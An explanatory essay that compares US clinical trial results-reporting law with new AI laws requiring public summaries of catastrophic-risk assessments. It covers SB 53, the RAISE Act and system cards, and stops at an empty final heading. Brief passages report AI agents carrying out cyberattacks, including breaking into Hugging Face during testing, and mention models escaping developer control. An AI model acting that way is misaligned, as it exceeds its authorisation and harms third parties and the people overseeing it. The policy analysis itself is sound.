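# Clinical trial results reporting laws as a precedent for public summaries of AI risk assessments

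## Background on trial reporting and AI capability assessments

A results reporting mandate is a legal duty to publish what a study found, whether or not the finding is favourable. The United States has had one for many trials of drugs and medical devices since 2007, and European law also requires a summary for readers without medical training. California's SB 53 and laws in other jurisdictions now require companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish summaries of how they tested a new model for catastrophic risk. Nearly two decades of experience with the medical mandate, including its failures, make it a useful precedent for the AI laws.

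### Clinical trials and the public registry

In a clinical trial, researchers assign volunteers to a treatment according to a written plan, called the protocol, and measure the effects on their health. Each group of volunteers is called an arm. Often one arm takes the new drug and another takes a placebo, which looks and tastes the same but has no active ingredient. In a randomised trial, volunteers are assigned to arms at random. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the investigators know who is getting which treatment.

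Drug trials come in phases, which the *Glossary of Common Site Terms* on the US trial registry describes in plain language. Phase 1 usually takes healthy volunteers and looks for the most frequent and serious side effects. Phase 2 gathers first data on whether the drug works in people who have the disease. Phase 3 extends this to other populations, doses and drug combinations, and phase 4 covers studies after the drug has reached the market. (There is also a phase 0, with very small exposures and no aim of treating anyone.)

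A trial's protocol names in advance what the researchers will measure. US regulations define the relevant terms in *What definitions apply to this part?*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. A primary outcome measure is the one of greatest importance in the protocol, usually the one the researchers used to work out how many participants they needed. A secondary outcome measure is less important but still part of the analysis plan. For each, the sponsor has to give a name, a metric and a time point, such as the change on a named rating scale after eight weeks in a depression trial. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a person's participation, whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it. A company therefore cannot leave a heart attack out of the count by deciding that the drug did not cause it. An adverse event counts as serious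 if, for example, it leads to death, a hospital stay or lasting incapacity.

The sponsor is the company, university or agency that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. US law requires the "responsible party" to report. This is the sponsor, unless the sponsor delegates the role to a lead investigator who controls the data and has the right to publish them. The reporting deadline is counted from the primary completion date, the day researchers examine or treat the last participant for the main outcome. Trials that stop early also have a primary completion date.

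The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular condition and population once its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other uses, a practice called off-label prescribing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts medical research, and its National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry and results database. According to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*, sponsors or investigators supply the information, studies stay on the site once registered, and readers can see every change to a study's record. The site does not list every US study because the law does not require all of them to be registered.

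### How reporting became law

Congress first required a registry of clinical trials in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The NIH had to list trials testing the effectiveness of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, so that patients, their doctors and others could find out about them. ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public on 29 February 2000, with no requirement to post results. *History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's own chronology, notes that the site held mainly NIH-funded studies at the time.

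Calls for companies to report trial results intensified in 2004 over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. On 2 June, Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued its maker, GlaxoSmithKline. The FDA had approved the drug only for adults, but the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* put US prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002 at about 2.1 million. The company had run three randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials in young people with major depression and published only Study 329, whose results were mixed. In Study 377 the drug did no better than placebo on either primary measure, and in Study 701 placebo did better than the drug. The state also alleged that, across the three trials, certain possibly suicide-related behaviours were about twice as common among those taking paroxetine, and that the company had recorded suicidal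 thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a category that also covered crying and mood swings. In a 1998 internal document, the company set a target to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial damage.

These were allegations, and no court ruled on them. A company spokeswoman quoted in CNN/Money's *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil* (2004) said that regulators worldwide had received all the paediatric studies. The state largely agreed, stating that the company gave the FDA the final reports of all three trials in 2002. By June 2003 the British regulator had advised against treating depression in under-18s with the drug. Regulators did get the evidence, if late, but prescribing doctors had one published article, some conference material and letters from the company that, by the state's account, left out Study 701. A system in which companies disclose only to a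 regulator can work as designed and still leave doctors with incomplete evidence.

*GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results* (Dyer, 2004) described the suit as the first by a US public authority against a drug company for allegedly concealing trial results. The suit ended within three months. GlaxoSmithKline denied fraud, paid $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website (*Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*, Los Angeles Times). For later trials, it promised results within ten months of a drug's approval. These terms were a real concession, but they applied only to GlaxoSmithKline.

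In 2005, the editors of leading medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication, and Maine passed a law, repealed in 2011, that required manufacturers to post results for drugs sold there. State attorneys general reached more settlements, including one with Pfizer over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex. The FDLI Update (2009) lists that settlement among the forerunners of the federal law. It is hard to measure how much the Paxil case influenced Congress. *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency*, a journal article on the history, places the federal act directly after the antidepressant scandals and argues that voluntary and ethical rules had failed because they were not enforced.

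The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) became law on 27 September 2007. Section 801 widened the set of trials that sponsors had to register, required summary results for some of them, and set penalties of up to $10,000 a day and loss of NIH grants. Registration under the new terms began in December 2007, results reporting for trials of approved products in September 2008, and adverse event reporting in September 2009.

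Congress left some of the harder questions to regulators, including whether sponsors should have to report trials of products that the FDA had never approved, whether they should upload the full protocol, and whether a narrative summary could avoid being misleading or promotional. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of both the NIH and the FDA, took nine years to settle on a regulation. It published a proposal in November 2014 and received nearly 900 comments, most supportive and about 60 per cent nearly identical. Device makers and drug companies objected that early disclosure would give away confidential information and weaken the incentive to invest.

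HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), usually called the Final Rule and codified as 42 CFR Part 11, took effect on 18 January 2017, and sponsors had until 18 April to comply. It extended results reporting to trials of unapproved products. HHS reasoned that failed trials of these products were the least likely to reach a journal, since a company with no product to sell has little reason to write up a failure. *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* (2016) shows that sponsors now had to upload the protocol and statistical analysis plan, but the list of required results items does not include a narrative summary. Results are normally due one year after the primary completion date, but a sponsor can delay for up to two more years by certifying that the product is still in development or that the sponsor will soon seek approval for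 a new use.

The Final Rule governs only how sponsors report data they already have. HHS said explicitly that it does not dictate how to design a trial or which data to collect. HHS estimated the annual cost at $59.6 million, mostly for staff time spent organising and submitting information. It expected the rule to reduce repeats of failed or unsafe trials, give doctors a fuller evidence base, and end what it called "secret" trials, whose existence or results never become public.

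### Dangerous-capability evaluations and system cards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Developers run several kinds. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions and the tester scores the answers. In red-teaming, people try to get harmful help from the model by any means they can think of. The human uplift study most resembles a clinical trial. Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model versus ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning participants at random.

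A low score on a capability test is hard to interpret without details of how the test was run. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They point out that a low score may mean the model is weak, but it may also result from poor elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. Safeguards left on during the test can also lower the score. The nearest equivalent in a drug trial would be giving too low a dose.

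Developers publish the results in a document that accompanies a new model, called a system card, model card or model report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its alignment, meaning roughly whether it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic compares its findings with thresholds it set itself. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

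The card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gives an example of results being compared with such a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results. In one exercise, participants used the model to work on a scientific scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2.

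Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have changed it. Study 701 was easier to interpret because the company had named its primary measure beforehand, and the drug did worse than placebo on it. The 15 days and the participants' opinions are also estimates of what people would have managed without the model, which a placebo arm measures. In Anthropic's defence, CB-2 describes a general ability that no single test captures, and the company weighs a whole set of evaluations. That makes its verdict closer to an FDA approval decision than to the result of one trial. However, the American reporting duty covers only trial results, and the FDA decides on approval, whereas in a system card the same company reports the results and gives the verdict.

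When a threshold has a number, outsiders can at least argue about whether it has been met. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, a threshold the company uses for AI research ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz used it to dispute Anthropic's finding for Mythos 5.2.

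A long report can still be unclear. Google issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, but in *Gemini 4 Argon* Mowshowitz complained that he often found scores he could not interpret. McCaslin and colleagues argue more broadly that model reports frequently omit basic details of method and that no reporting standard is widely used. They cite medicine as a warning, because the drug company Merck obscured worrying heart data on its painkiller Vioxx for years, and as an example to follow, because the CONSORT guidelines specify what a journal article about a trial should contain. They add that not every lesson from medicine will apply to AI.

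A system card is more like the website GlaxoSmithKline agreed to set up in 2004 than like ClinicalTrials.gov. In both cases, the company publishes on its own site and largely chooses what its tables contain. Over the following decade, US law replaced that arrangement for drug trials with a common form, a deadline and a public register where anyone could check for missing results. Which of these made the published summaries informative, and would the same ones work for AI?

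## What AI laws require developers to publish about their assessments

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three require the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they do not specify what a summary must contain, so it is hard to say how much a developer must disclose.

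### California's transparency report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Public.Law's online copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven items that every report must include: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A report could include all seven without informing readers whether the model is dangerous.

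The safety content comes from a further duty on large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to meet the framework for that model

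The framework is a separate document that the developer writes, publishes and reviews at least once a year. It must cover ten topics set by the state, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. Since the summaries cover only assessments under the framework, a company has a good deal of control over what it must later summarise. If its framework provides for four biology tests and its staff also run a fifth, the law does not clearly require the company to mention the fifth.

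US trial law also leaves study design to the people who run trials, but the Final Rule requires them to report specific data about the ones they ran. SB 53 requires summaries but no particular data.

California's AI law does better on timing than trial reporting laws. Trial sponsors have a year or more to report, while AI developers must publish by the day they release a model. People can read the summary, whatever its quality, as soon as they can use the model.

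A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card. The statute encourages, but expressly does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. The lack of detail was probably deliberate, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis records that amendments in 2025 simplified the bill's disclosure requirements.

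### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

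This safeguard covers only material that a developer writes into the document and then removes. A company that leaves an awkward result out of its summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to mark the gap or give a reason. The redaction rule therefore matters less for shorter summaries. Free-text accounts of trial results have a similar problem, but a missing entry in a required table is visible.

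No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Because a summary can mislead by omission, the rule against misleading statements is the provision most likely to apply to a developer that hides a bad result. The rule does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed that exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

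Exempting honest misjudgements makes sense because methods for testing AI are still new, and a developer liable for every such error might publish as little as possible. But an outsider who suspects a summary is misleading usually cannot see the test data that would prove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

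State attorneys general can also use older, general laws to challenge a company's account of its own safety testing, as New York did in its 2004 suit over Paxil. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he accuses the company of breaching consumer protection law by misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely, and of creating a public nuisance. The court has not ruled on these claims.

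### Confidential summaries of internal use

Companies use their most capable models internally, often for months before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. Only the office receives the summary, and the law exempts it from public records requests.

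Earlier drafts of the bill would have made these assessments public, but amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Publishing a document about an unreleased model may disclose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in testing, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. People who read system cards would learn about released models but might not learn about a more capable one already in use inside the company.

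The California Legislature also instructed the office to set up a confidential channel for these summaries. The office had not yet released its official reporting system when Mondaq published *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for in-house lawyers, but the office's website gave contact details for reports.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

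New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four summaries as SB 53 and has the same rules on redaction and misleading statements. But New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten framework topics, a phrase that isn't in the California text. They must also send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

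In its findings, the New York legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The disclosures the law requires are more clearly mandatory than standardised. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement in a form that the office prescribes, but the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people. No such form exists for the test results. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* points out that the office may adopt rules to implement the law, so New York could standardise the summaries without new legislation.

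The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) went further on format, requiring the four summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". (An engrossed bill includes the amendments made in its first chamber but may differ from the final law.) The bill also provided for a yearly independent audit and a public summary of the auditor's findings. After the governor signed it, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that a system card would still suffice and that better disclosure was again encouraged but optional.

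Machine-readable text makes it easier to collect and search many reports. Comparing results across companies by computer also requires labeled fields for the score, the threshold and the number of participants. The Illinois bill did not specify any such fields, so a developer could meet its format requirement with a single sentence in a machine-readable file.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter sends a full Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The company publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

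| Law or code | Recipient | What the developer provides | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public | Transparency report with four summaries | By the model's release | Website; a system card will do |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential; no set contents |
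| New York RAISE Act | Public | Transparency report with the same four summaries | By the model's release | Website; a system card will do |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Confidential; no set contents |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed) | Public | Transparency report with the same four summaries | By the model's release | Website; summaries in machine-readable format |
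| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed) | State emergency management agency | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the agency agrees to | Confidential; no set contents |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Full Model Report | Around the time the model enters the EU market | Detailed report |
| EU Code of Practice | Public | Summarised version of the Model Report | Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summary, with sensitive details removed |

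The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state laws share core priorities with international approaches, though it calls the consensus imperfect. An especially important difference for public summaries is that the AI Office holds the full report, so it can check whether the public version is fair. None of the three state laws requires a developer to give the government the full assessment behind its public summary.

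The European arrangement also has a weakness, which the Paxil case illustrates. A regulator that holds the evidence helps the public only if it checks the published version against that evidence and acts when they disagree.

### How short can a summary be?

New York's law defines sixteen terms, including "person" and "property", and the Illinois bill defines fifteen. Neither list includes "summary", and section 22757.12 in California gives no length, level of detail or list of figures. An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that a company called Northfield has tested whether its new model could help people make a biological weapon. Its summary might consist of one sentence:

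> Northfield tested whether its new model could help non-specialists plan work towards a biological weapon. An outside laboratory graded the plans. The model stayed below the threshold in Northfield's framework, and Northfield applied the safeguards the framework provides for.

Or it might take a page:

> Under Northfield's framework, a model is dangerous in biology if it at least doubles the share of non-specialists who can write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory task. Northfield randomly assigned 80 people with a first degree in biology to two groups of 40, one using the new model with its safeguards switched off and the other using internet search. Each person had eight hours to plan a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Merrow Laboratory, which Northfield paid, wrote the marking scheme before the study began and graded every plan without knowing which group the author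 belonged to. Merrow did not choose the task and had no access to the model. Eleven of the 40 people with the model wrote a workable plan (28 per cent), compared with six of the 40 with internet search (15 per cent). The model therefore raised the success rate by a factor of 1.8, just under the threshold of 2. The study was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.75 to 4.5, so the true effect could be zero or well above the threshold. The result may also understate what the model can do, because participants had only an hour to practise with it and Northfield tested a version from six weeks before release. The released version scores higher on written biology questions. Northfield concluded that the model was below the threshold. Because the result was close and uncertain, it applied the safeguards that its framework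 provides for models above the threshold, and it will repeat the study with 400 people.

The page-long version would almost certainly satisfy all three state laws. The single sentence is a harder case. It touches on each of the four items that California requires, since it names the assessment, gives a result of sorts, states what the outside laboratory did and mentions a further step under the framework.

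A lawyer for the state could argue that a summary must convey the main points, and that the main point here is how uncertain the result was. On this view, "stayed below the threshold" states Northfield's conclusion but omits the results. This argument is serious because courts often give undefined words their ordinary meaning.

The sentence would probably pass, because the statute's structure supports Northfield's position. The statute encourages best practice but does not require it, which suggests that legislators regarded fuller disclosure as optional. In New York, the words "in detail" apply to the framework but do not appear in the paragraph on summaries, and a court could take that omission as deliberate.

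The state would have a better case under the ban on misleading statements. Many readers would take the sentence to mean that the study had ruled out a dangerous effect, which a study of 80 people could not do. But the sentence is literally true, and Northfield could say that it honestly reported its best estimate. Prosecutors would have a far stronger case if they found an internal message showing that staff chose the short version to avoid questions, much as the Paxil complaint relied on GlaxoSmithKline's 1998 plan for managing its data. Without such a message, the good-faith exception might well protect the company.

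In practice, leading developers publish far more than a sentence. Competition, reputation and professional norms seem to account for much of this, since the statutes require so little. These pressures are weakest when a result is embarrassing, which is also when readers most need the details. Long reports can also be unclear, as Mowshowitz found with Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Some AI laws do specify what a report must contain. In New York and Illinois, a report of a serious safety incident must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, requires an audit report to include its scope and objectives, its results with supporting documents, and remedies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent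 AI Auditors*. A similar list for assessment summaries could be short. The invented page above is informative mainly because it gives the threshold, the comparison group, the number of participants, the uncertainty and the limits of the test.

### Proposals for more detailed disclosure

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice. It describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

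The Carnegie report describes the level of detail required in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California handles risk for years. This choice also affects the summaries. A framework that says only that the company will "assess biological risk" gives the company little to summarise, while one that names a test, a comparison group and a numerical threshold lets readers check the summary against it. A rule could require companies to report a test's sample size, threshold and limits without naming any benchmark. This would address the argument for flexibility, which is that tests change quickly and a form written in 2026 might soon require figures from obsolete benchmarks.

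Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have first-hand knowledge of the law, and some contributors to their report have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They are a reason to read its advice on company discretion with some care, though they do not show that the advice is wrong.

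California's government published its own proposals in the same month, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the document with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. After a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom had ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes to the law. The order covered independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

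Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework. The main change in the new proposal is that the state would set baseline standards that every company must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and release, as Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. These standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would refer to national and international standards. If the state used them to define what a summary must contain, Northfield could no longer choose whether to publish a sentence or a page.

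Other recommendations would give the government more information without necessarily giving the public more. Licensed verification organisations would test models and send regulators their unredacted findings, providing an independent check that SB 53 lacks. Developers would have 48 hours, down from 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists these proposals alongside an emergency shutdown power, but lists no template for the public summary.

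The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, when they were due to return to Sacramento.

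## Which trials and which AI models the duty covers

Even a detailed template for AI summaries would apply only to the models that the law covers. In the US, the government's reading of two words in the trial reporting statute excused sponsors from reporting potentially hundreds of trials, until a journalist and a doctor sued.

### The test for an applicable clinical trial

A sponsor must report results only for an "applicable clinical trial". For drugs, the eCFR defines this as a controlled clinical investigation, other than a phase 1 trial, of a drug or biological product that comes under the FDA's approval laws.

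Under the regulation, a trial is "controlled" if it has at least one arm and a prespecified outcome measure, even if it has no placebo group. For example, if 30 patients all take the same new cancer drug and researchers compare each tumour with its size at the start, the trial is controlled because the patients' own starting measurements serve as the comparison. Under a narrower definition, a sponsor could have avoided the duty by leaving out the placebo arm.

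For devices, the study must compare health outcomes, such as survival, between people who receive the device and a control. The definition excludes small feasibility trials and prototype tests that mainly measure feasibility, so a ten-patient study of whether surgeons can position a new heart valve would normally be excluded. The duty also covers FDA-ordered studies of how a marketed device performs in children, even if they are not trials. It does not cover expanded access, in which a company supplies an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients outside a trial.

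Phase 1 and feasibility studies are usually small and show little about whether a product works, so there is a reasonable case for exempting them. But the exemption means an early trial can uncover a serious side effect without anyone having to tell the public.

The NIH closes part of this gap through its grants. Its policy on sharing trial information, which took effect on the same day as the Final Rule, covers every clinical trial it funds, in whole or in part. That includes phase 1 trials, feasibility studies and trials of behavioural treatments, which involve no drug or device. A university testing a talking therapy with NIH money must therefore report its results, while a company running the same trial with its own money does not have to.

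### Deadlines and certified delays

The sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so the public can learn of it long before it has results. The sponsor can delay the one-year deadline for results by certifying that it is still developing an unapproved product.

Suppose researchers examine the last participant on 30 June 2024. The results are due by 30 June 2025, but on that day the company certifies that it is still seeking the drug's first approval. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 March 2026, the company must report within 30 days, by 31 March. If the drug is still in development, the company must report by 30 June 2027, two years after the certification. The delay keeps data about an unfinished product from competitors for up to two years.

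### Seife v. HHS

In the preamble to the 2016 Final Rule, HHS said it would use a product's status on the trial's primary completion date to decide whether the trial had studied an approved product. Most trials that support a drug's FDA approval finish before that approval, so under this reading they studied unapproved products.

The rule required results for unapproved products too, but only for trials that ended after it took effect in January 2017. If a trial ended between September 2007 and January 2017, before the FDA approved the product, the sponsor never had to report the results. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York pointed out in its *Memorandum and Order* (2020) in *Seife v. HHS* that this held even if the results showed that a drug used by thousands of Americans was unsafe or ineffective.

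Charles Seife, an investigative journalist, and Peter Lurie, a doctor and former FDA official who runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), sued in December 2018. One of two examples Seife gave from his own research was eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare genetic disease. It costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The FDA's reviewers thought its first two trials were too flawed to show that it worked, but the head of the agency's drug centre approved it anyway. The results of one of those trials, Study 202, reached the registry in July 2019, a month after Seife noted in a court filing that they were missing.

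His other example was the antibiotic omadacycline, which the FDA approved in 2018. Its maker, Paratek, had claimed it enrolled 790 patients in a trial that began in 2009. When the company ended the trial early in 2012, the registry listed 143. Seife could find no results anywhere.

In her ruling of 24 February 2020, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald first considered whether the plaintiffs had a right to sue. Seife did, because he wanted the missing results to judge whether drugs were safe and effective. Lurie did not have that right on this claim, because he wanted the results to compare registries, and she saw no sign that Congress had passed the law for that purpose.

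The statute requires the registry to include basic results, such as the outcomes and the characteristics of participants, for each applicable trial of a drug that "is approved". The judge read "is" as the present tense, and the government's lawyers conceded the point. So once the FDA approves a drug, the sponsor must report the results of every applicable trial of it, including those that ended before approval.

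Another provision supported her reading. When a trial ends before a product's first approval, the sponsor "shall submit" the results within 30 days after the approval. HHS argued that this only set a deadline that would apply if the department chose to require those results. The judge replied that "shall submit" creates a duty. The department's discretion covered only expanded results, such as the protocol and narrative summaries, and only for products that remained unapproved.

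HHS also reasoned that because every trial of an unapproved product is completed before approval, every trial completed before approval must be of an unapproved product. The judge called this illogical. If the FDA approves a drug a year after a trial ends, the trial was completed before approval, but the drug is now approved.

The department's complaint about fairness was stronger. Sponsors would have to go back and report nearly a decade of trials that HHS had said they could leave out. The judge answered that sponsors had known since 2007 what the statute required, and that HHS had caused the problem itself by issuing a contrary reading almost six years after its deadline for writing the rule. The judge may have overstated how clear the law had been, since Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises trial sponsors, wrote that few reporting issues had caused more confusion.

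Under a doctrine called Auer deference, US courts often accept a government agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. The judge refused to do so here because the regulation merely repeated the statute, so HHS was interpreting Congress's words, not its own. Under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, courts also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The judge noted doubts about whether Chevron could apply to a reading that appeared only in a preamble, but she did not have to decide because she found the statute unambiguous. She set aside HHS's interpretation and left the text of the rule alone, because its words meant the same as the statute's.

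The plaintiffs, Seife and Lurie, lost their second claim. Under the law, the NIH "shall" mark the registry entry of any trial whose sponsor fails to report, and the public must be able to search for these notices. The NIH had posted none. The judge reasoned that a notice must state any penalty and whether the sponsor has corrected the violation, and that neither fact exists until the FDA has formally notified the sponsor. The FDA can choose whether to notify sponsors, and courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Seife and Lurie had established which trials the law covers but had not obtained the public notices that would show which sponsors were breaking it. They considered appealing on this point, according to CSPI's *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data*.

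The government did not appeal. On 28 July 2020 the NIH accepted the ruling in the questions and answers on its registry site and told sponsors to submit the affected results "as soon as possible". It warned that it and the FDA might act against sponsors who did not, but Ropes & Gray noted that it set no deadline.

There is little evidence of what sponsors then reported. CSPI had expected results from potentially hundreds of trials. *The Lost Decade* (2021), a commentary by the health policy scholar Y. Tony Yang and a colleague, doubted that the ruling would have much practical effect without enforcement. It listed trials that still had no results on the registry, including one of the leukaemia drug decitabine in children. A few examples cannot show how many sponsors complied. To find out, an outsider would have to compare each trial's completion date with the product's FDA approval date.

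### Computing power and revenue

Coverage under California's SB 53 depends on the size of both the model and the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. That total includes any later fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁵ therefore counts as a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

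Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The developer can estimate it before training begins, which makes the rule predictable, but better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. The definition also leaves out specialised models, however much computing power they use. A model that only designs proteins might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon than a general chatbot, but its developer would not have to report on it.

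A company might also cross the threshold by building on another developer's model. Suppose one developer publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵. The modified model seems to pass the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the second company has used only 2 × 10²⁵. It could argue that the law does not apply to it, and so could the first developer, whose own model was below the threshold.

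Only large frontier developers must summarise their risk assessments. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose total was $400 million in 2026 could release the world's most capable model in 2027 and publish only the seven basic items. US trial law has no comparable exemption for smaller companies, so a start-up with a single drug must report a phase 2 trial just as Pfizer must.

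The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a company with low revenue is not necessarily behind the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The second criterion is important because private companies need not publish their revenue, and developers often keep their computing totals secret.

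The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company that tests whether its model encourages self-harm in individual users does not have to summarise the results, even if they are bad.

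### Small updates and models used inside the company

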